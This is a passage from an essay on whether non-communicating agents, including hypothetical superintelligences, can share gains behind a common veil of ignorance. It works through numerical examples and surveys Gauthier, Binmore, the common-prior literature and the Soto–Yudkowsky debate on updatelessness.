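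Gauthier nevertheless agrees with the updateless view on one point. He thinks it is rational to become a *constrained maximiser*, an agent that keeps a beneficial bargain even when it would gain more by breaking it, as long as it can expect others to do the same. People can partly detect one another's dispositions, so those who keep their word receive more offers. A constrained maximiser may therefore act against its own interest when the time comes. But it judges the bargain from its actual position, not from a state of ignorance it was never in.

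In the 90/10 example, this leaves nothing to agree on after the toss. But the agents can still both gain from a deal if each one's resources are better suited to making what the other wants. Suppose A has 90 units, each of which makes one paperclip or four lollipops, and B has 10 units, each of which makes four paperclips or one lollipop. Without a deal, there are 90 paperclips and 10 lollipops. If B uses all its units for paperclips and A uses some of its own for lollipops, both can gain, even though each knows exactly how strong it is.

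Gauthier's rule for dividing such gains compares what each party concedes with the most it could have claimed. Here, A could get at most 127.5 paperclips without leaving B worse off than with no deal, and B could get at most 160 lollipops without leaving A worse off. With square-root utility as before, each agent gives up the same fraction, about 42 per cent, of the difference between its utility at that maximum and its utility without a deal. A then spends about 19 units on lollipops, for a total of about 111 paperclips and 76 lollipops.

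Gauthier also restricts what counts as an actual position, since he doesn't let people improve their terms by making others worse off. Without a restriction like this, a strong agent could threaten to harm others unless it got a better deal. Treutlein shows that if a bargain starts from the threats each party would choose, it can leave somebody worse off than if everyone had served their own values. He thinks threats should matter less between agents who never communicate, though he leaves open what the right starting point is.

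The economist Ken Binmore tries to use the veil while still accounting for differences in power. In *Natural Justice* (2005) and earlier books, he argues that no outside authority enforces the most basic social arrangements, so they last only if nobody can gain by abandoning them unilaterally. Societies usually have many such arrangements to choose from, and he thinks people evolved to imagine themselves in one another's places because it helped them agree on one. In his account, people can use the veil to choose among stable arrangements, but it cannot make an unstable one work.

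Repetition can give a strong agent a reason to keep sharing. Suppose A and B toss the coin again every round, observe what the other does, and stop sharing for good as soon as either keeps everything. A strong agent that keeps its units gains 2.42 now and loses about 0.75 on average in every later round. It does better by sharing if each round has at least a 76 per cent chance of being followed by another. If one toss determines who is strong forever, the weak agent cannot threaten to stop sharing later, so the agents have no stable sharing arrangement to choose from behind the veil.

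Binmore also argues that the veil loses its influence over time. His account needs a standard for comparing one person's utility with another's, and he expects people to adapt that standard to their own advantage. Eventually, bargaining behind the veil leads to the same division as the Nash solution would give if the parties bargained openly from their actual power. Binmore's veil can help people agree quickly on how to handle a new situation, but it gives the strong no lasting reason to accept less than their power would get them.

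### Possible selves and existing counterparts

A strong agent's weak self is only a possibility, which is a difficulty for all these replies. The problem changes if both outcomes exist. Suppose A controls 90 units and B controls 10 in one universe, and their positions are reversed in another. A in the first universe knows that it is strong, but it also knows that a strong B in the second universe could make paperclips.

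If A cares about paperclips in both universes, it loses 2.42 by sharing in the first and gains 3.91 in the second, provided the strong B there also shares. An updateful A can accept this trade because doing so doesn't require it to give weight to anything it knows to be false. A still faces the prisoner's dilemma between policies, so sharing is worthwhile only if it makes B's sharing at least about 62 percentage points more likely. If A isn't sure that the second universe exists, it has to be at least 62 per cent confident that it does, even if B is certain to match A's choice there.

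| | Other outcome merely possible | Other outcome exists elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful, cares only about its own universe | Keep | Keep |
| Updateful, cares about its good everywhere | Keep | Share, if B matches |
| Updateless with an even prior | Share, if B would have matched | Share, if B matches |

The gain depends on diminishing returns within each universe. If A's utility were the square root of all the units spent on paperclips across both universes, the deal would achieve nothing, since 100 units would go to paperclips with or without it. Such an agent has no need for insurance against the bad outcome, because both outcomes already count toward its total. Treutlein mostly sets such values aside by assuming that each universe contributes separately to a player's utility, and acknowledges that this excludes people who value some good less when there is more of it elsewhere.

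With many universes, strong agents also have to decide whom to include. Treutlein finds that the Nash solution can be unstable because some group of players would do better cooperating only with each other. If each universe contributes separately, he proves that there is always some division of the payoffs that no group has reason to leave, at least when groups expect the worst efficient response from outsiders. But sometimes every such division leaves some player worse off than with no cooperation, because a deal between two players can harm a third.

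A strong paperclip maker has no reason to exclude weak ones, since they want the same thing. It also has a reason to cooperate with lollipop makers that are weak in its own universe, as long as lollipop makers are strong in enough others. But if lollipop makers control only 10 units in every universe, they can't offer enough in return to make a gift of 40 worthwhile, however many of them there are. An updateful paperclip maker would give them nothing, and an updateless one would share with them only if it had assigned enough prior weight to universes where their positions were reversed.

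## Would agents who never communicate end up behind the same veil?

A strong agent willing to keep the bargain still has to work out what the bargain is. If A and B could talk, they could agree on a prior and calculate the division from it. But they never communicate, so each has to work out alone what the two would have chosen behind the veil, and they may get different answers.

### What has to match

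Behind a veil over values, an agent's answer depends on its identity weights, how much of its knowledge it ignores, which parties it counts, and the scale it uses to compare their utilities. Suppose A gives both parties equal weight in the 90/10 example, so it divides the 100 units evenly whenever it is strong. Suppose also that B differs from A in only one of these respects. The table shows how many units go into paperclips when B is strong, and what A can expect before the toss.

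| How B differs from A | Units for paperclips when B is strong | A's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | 50 | 7.07 |
| Counts makers of red and green lollipops as two parties | 33 | 6.42 |
| Gives itself a weight of 0.6 | 31 | 6.31 |
| Doubles the scale of its own utility | 20 | 5.77 |
| Ignores its strength but not its values | 10 | 5.12 |

Without a deal, A would expect 6.32. A still gains a little if B counts an extra party, but the other mismatches leave it worse off than if it had never tried to share. In the last row, B would share in exchange for A's sharing, but A gives 40 units whatever B does, so B has no reason to reciprocate.

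Agents behind a veil over facts don't need identity weights or a common scale, but they can still ignore different amounts of information. Suppose A and B watch some practice tosses, which suggest that A has a 75 per cent chance of being strong. A uses this evidence, while B ignores it and assumes even odds. A then wants at least 62.5 guaranteed units and B wants at least 40, so no fixed division of 100 units satisfies both. If both had used the same odds, whatever they were, some fixed division would have satisfied them.

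They could still both gain from a deal that depends on the toss. For instance, A could get 75 units if it is strong and 36 if it is weak, with the rest going to B. Each would prefer this to no deal, given its own odds. But each would have to come up with the same deal alone, which would require realising that the other was using different odds.

Even a common prior doesn't guarantee that both agents benefit. If both give A a weight of 0.6, they agree that paperclips should get 69 units and lollipops 31, whichever agent is strong. B's utility is then 5.55, which is less than it would get without a deal. Both gain only if their common weight on A is between about 0.45 and 0.55.

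### The cost of favouring oneself

An obvious way for the priors to differ is for each agent's prior to favour that agent. If each gives itself a weight of 0.6, the strong agent keeps 69.2 units and spends 20.8 on the other's good, so each agent expects

½√69.2 + ½√30.8 = 6.93.

More generally, if each gives itself a weight p between 0.5 and 0.75, each expects 5/√(p² + (1 − p)²). The table compares this with the result when B favours itself and A still divides equally.

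| Weight on oneself | Units a strong agent keeps | Both favour themselves: each expects | Only B does: A / B expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 / 7.07 |
| 0.6 | 69 | 6.93 | 6.31 / 7.70 |
| 0.7 | 84 | 6.57 | 5.51 / 8.13 |
| 0.75 | 90 | 6.32 | 5.12 / 8.28 |

When both agents favour themselves at 0.6, they keep about four fifths of the gain from equal sharing. The loss is small because, near an even split, an extra unit is worth almost as much to the strong agent as to the weak one. But at 0.7 they keep only a third, and at 0.75 the strong agent gives nothing.

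If only B favours itself at 0.6, the two agents' combined utility falls even less, but A loses its entire gain and B does better than under equal sharing. B therefore benefits from a self-favouring prior, as long as A doesn't respond to it.

A could respond by sharing only with agents who would split everything evenly. Both would then expect 6.32 again, which is worse for A than having the same bias as B. A does better by giving exactly as much as B would give in A's place. If B would give 20.8 units, A gives 20.8 too, and each expects 6.93. This gives B a reason to be less biased, since both would expect 7.07 if B gave 40.

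This response requires A to predict how much B would give, which is harder than predicting whether B would give at all. The agents also can't both rely on it alone, because if each gives whatever the other would give, any amount is consistent with the rule, including nothing. At least one of them needs an independent view of the right amount, and that view has to come from a prior.

### Do rational agents have the same prior?

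Economists usually assume that everyone in a model starts with the same prior and that their beliefs differ only because they have seen different things. Harsanyi defended this assumption in his work on games with private information. As Aumann (1976) explains in *Agreeing to Disagree*, Harsanyi thought that people who had always received the same information had no rational basis for holding different probabilities. Hédoin (2016) notes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that Harsanyi made an almost parallel argument about the veil of ignorance, claiming that people with no private information about their identity would have the same preferences.

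Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

To prove this, we start with the set of possibilities that is common knowledge and divide it according to what the first person might have observed. That person's probability for the event is the same in every part, so it is also the probability across the whole set. The second person's probability equals that same number for the same reason.

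Aumann illustrates the result with a coin whose bias is unknown. Two people initially consider every bias equally likely, and each sees one toss. The first sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the second sees tails and puts it at 1/3. If they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

This doesn't help A and B much. They can't exchange probabilities, and the theorem assumes a common prior, so it can't show that they have one. Aumann acknowledges that the theorem might count against Harsanyi's view, since people who respect each other's opinions often still disagree. He doesn't think this is conclusive, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

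Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own utilities but not their own probabilities, when standard decision theory derives both separately for each person. He considers public disagreement perhaps the most compelling argument against assuming a common prior. Financial markets raise a related difficulty, because many people seem to trade on information. Halevy (1998), in *Trade Between Rational Agents as a Result of Asymmetric Information*, describes a theorem under which new information alone can't lead rational people with a common prior to trade if they have already made every worthwhile trade and their rationality is common knowledge.

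According to Hédoin, Morris finds that most defences of common priors are pragmatic. One is that economists could explain anything if they were free to choose each person's prior. Hédoin replies that economists already have this freedom with preferences. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also disputes the claim that anything can happen without a common prior. In any case, a rule that keeps economists from inventing convenient explanations gives a paperclip maker no reason to adopt a lollipop maker's prior.

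#### Could experience or culture supply one?

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, say that common priors are usually justified by learning. People observe a history of events, directly and through others, and this is supposed to give them the same picture of the world. But A and B may be in different universes with different histories. Even if they saw the same events, an updateless agent wouldn't use those events to revise the prior it uses to judge policies.

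Hédoin discusses community membership as another possible source of shared probabilities. People with a common history and common norms may expect the same things of one another. He doesn't think this fully explains how they come to share probabilities, and it helps even less with two machines that have nothing in common.

He also argues that no rule for choosing probabilities about other people's behaviour is rational for everyone. Suppose some criteria seem to pick out the correct prior. Ann's beliefs about a social event must account for what Bob will do, which depends on Bob's beliefs. If she doubts that Bob uses the criteria, she may have no reason to use them herself. Equal identity weights raise the same problem. A may find them natural but expect B to count agents instead of parties, and then equal weights won't lead A to the division B expects.

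In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, Faruk Gul questions what it means to talk about a time before anyone had information. People may have had different beliefs at that time if it existed, and if it didn't, it is unclear what a common prior refers to. Aumann replied that this earlier stage can be hypothetical, like other idealised situations in formal theories. Hédoin objects that this reply works only if people with the same information must have the same probabilities, which is the point in dispute. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, try to give the assumption a meaning when there was no earlier stage. An updateless agent needs more than that, because it must have an actual prior to choose its policy.

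### Where did the prior come from?

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, offers a different argument, based on how agents came to have their priors. He asks each agent to imagine its beliefs before it knew which priors it and the others would receive. He calls these beliefs a *pre-prior*. An agent is *pre-rational* if its prior is what it would get by updating its pre-prior on the fact that everyone received the priors they did. For agent A and an event E, this means

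q(E | A has prior p, B has prior r) = p(E),

where q is A's pre-prior.

Let E be the event that the coin makes A strong. A's prior gives E probability 0.6, and B's gives it 0.4. If A accepts that their designers assigned these priors at random, independently of the coin, then swapping the priors would not have changed the probability of E. But pre-rationality requires A's pre-prior to give E probability 0.6 under the actual assignment and 0.4 under the swapped one, so A can't be pre-rational while accepting this account of the priors' origin.

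Hanson gives the example of two astronomers who have seen the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each must think that their own prior would have been different only if the size of the universe had been likely to be different, and that the other's prior doesn't track the truth in this way, except to the extent that it varies with their own. They can't believe that the disagreement comes from genes for optimism or pessimism, because genetic inheritance works the same way for both of them and has nothing to do with the size of the universe. Hanson concludes that if pre-rational agents agree closely enough on how their priors arose, those priors must be identical.

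This is the strongest of these arguments against self-favouring beliefs about the coin, and it doesn't require A and B to communicate or have the same pre-prior. But they must agree about where their priors came from, and agents with different designers might not. A could think that its designers had tested the coin and B's had guessed, while B thinks the reverse. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum post on Hanson's paper, describes his argument as worth careful thought but "not clearly right". Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who helped develop decision theories closely related to the updateless one, views priors differently and thinks that finding a bias in the process that produced a prior isn't automatically a reason to give it up, because no chain of justification is free of bias at every step.

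Hanson's argument also applies more easily to beliefs about the coin than to identity weights. If an identity weight of 0.6 expresses how much an agent cares about a party, it isn't an estimate of any fact. Even if A's designers admitted that they chose the weight arbitrarily, A could still care about paperclips that much.

### How much to ignore

In 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless agents, challenged the idea that updatelessness alone would keep superintelligences from conflict. He argued that even if they were all updateless, they would still have to decide which information to ignore, and he thinks every answer to that depends on an agent's beliefs.

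To show why, he replaces the coin in the counterfactual mugging with the trillionth digit of pi. An agent that lets its choice depend on the digit will refuse to pay if the digit goes against it, so it can't benefit from being willing to pay. But knowing the digit might help it elsewhere, perhaps in mathematics. If the agent knew that the digit would help it only in answering a quiz question, it could use the digit in the quiz and ignore it everywhere else. In practice, agents don't know in advance all the ways a piece of information could help or hurt them. They face the same choice about every other digit and every theorem, so they always have more to decide.

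The earlier game of Chicken shows how the answer depends on the prior. An updateless driver whose prior is that 5 per cent of drivers are crazy will ignore the other driver's move, while one whose prior is 15 per cent will take it into account, and both are following the theory correctly.

An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to ignore, because that decision would depend on what it had learned. Soto also points out that agents can't always be ranked by how updateless they are, since one might ignore the coin but use the digit of pi while another does the opposite. He and Demski had tried to combine learning with the benefits of commitment, but their framework left open exactly what to update on, which he calls a free parameter. Agents may also stop learning at different points because each wants to commit before the others do.

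Soto doesn't claim to have proved that agents can't converge. They might notice that some kinds of information are usually safe to use, and this might be enough for superintelligences to coordinate without trouble. He also finds it unclear whether competition would favour updateful agents. They might survive longer because they bet less on their priors, but others might exploit them and take most of their resources. He thinks a superintelligence's decision theory might depend largely on its training and history.

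He concludes that it isn't looking "very likely (> 80%)" that most superintelligences will converge on the same level of updatelessness, that this level will be high, or that all of them will be able to step behind "approximately the same veil of ignorance" for acausal trade. He also doesn't expect them to easily reach Pareto-optimal outcomes when they can interact. He personally would call this whole list "unlikely (< 50%)". Neither figure is for a shared veil alone, and his wording allows a probability just below one half.

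He is also considering a demanding kind of convergence, in which superintelligences could trade with all kinds of minds, including humans. A and B only have to match each other, and the 90/10 example suggests that they can tolerate some differences as long as neither is much more biased than the other. But they would still have to find out that they were a suitable match, and agents may have reasons to make this difficult. A commenter on Soto's post pointed out that an agent can base its decisions on quantum randomness or obscure details of its own past, which even a far more powerful predictor would struggle to simulate.

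### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky objected that Soto had described updateless agents as if they were afraid of information. In his view, an updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to each new fact as its past self would have wanted. It would have reason to stay ignorant only if another agent punished it just for having learned something, and Yudkowsky thinks the punisher would have to give up some of its own value to do so.

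Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, and said he had exaggerated their fear of information to make the post easier for non-specialists. He meant that an agent has to decide whether its actions should *depend* on a piece of information. If they do, the agent can respond well to others, but others can also exploit the agent. Agents with different priors will make this decision differently, so they may adopt incompatible policies. He compared this to a negotiation in which each side has a different idea of what is fair.

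Yudkowsky's reply doesn't answer Soto's argument on this point, because an agent can be consistent with its own past self without being consistent with the other agent. Suppose A and B both know every fact about the coin and about each other, and both still act on their priors. If A's prior leads to a 50/50 split and B's leads to 69/31, they will still divide the units differently.

Soto said he had seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on beliefs or ideas of fairness that let them coordinate, and he asked Yudkowsky to point him to one. He also maintained that updateless agents would probably do worse on average in complex environments, because they can get stuck with bad priors and fail to coordinate. Yudkowsky does not address either claim in his comment. It is also unclear how often agents can profit by exploiting one another's use of information. Yudkowsky's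 remark about punishment concerns agents that punish others merely for learning, but in Chicken a driver can profit from an opponent who responds to what the driver does.

A later commenter defended open-minded updatelessness as a way to decide when to revise a prior. If an agent knows of a specific danger in revising, it can take that into account. If it doesn't, the commenter thought it would be arbitrary to assume that revising is harmful. But A and B may know of different dangers, so even if both accept this advice, one may revise its prior while the other keeps the old one.
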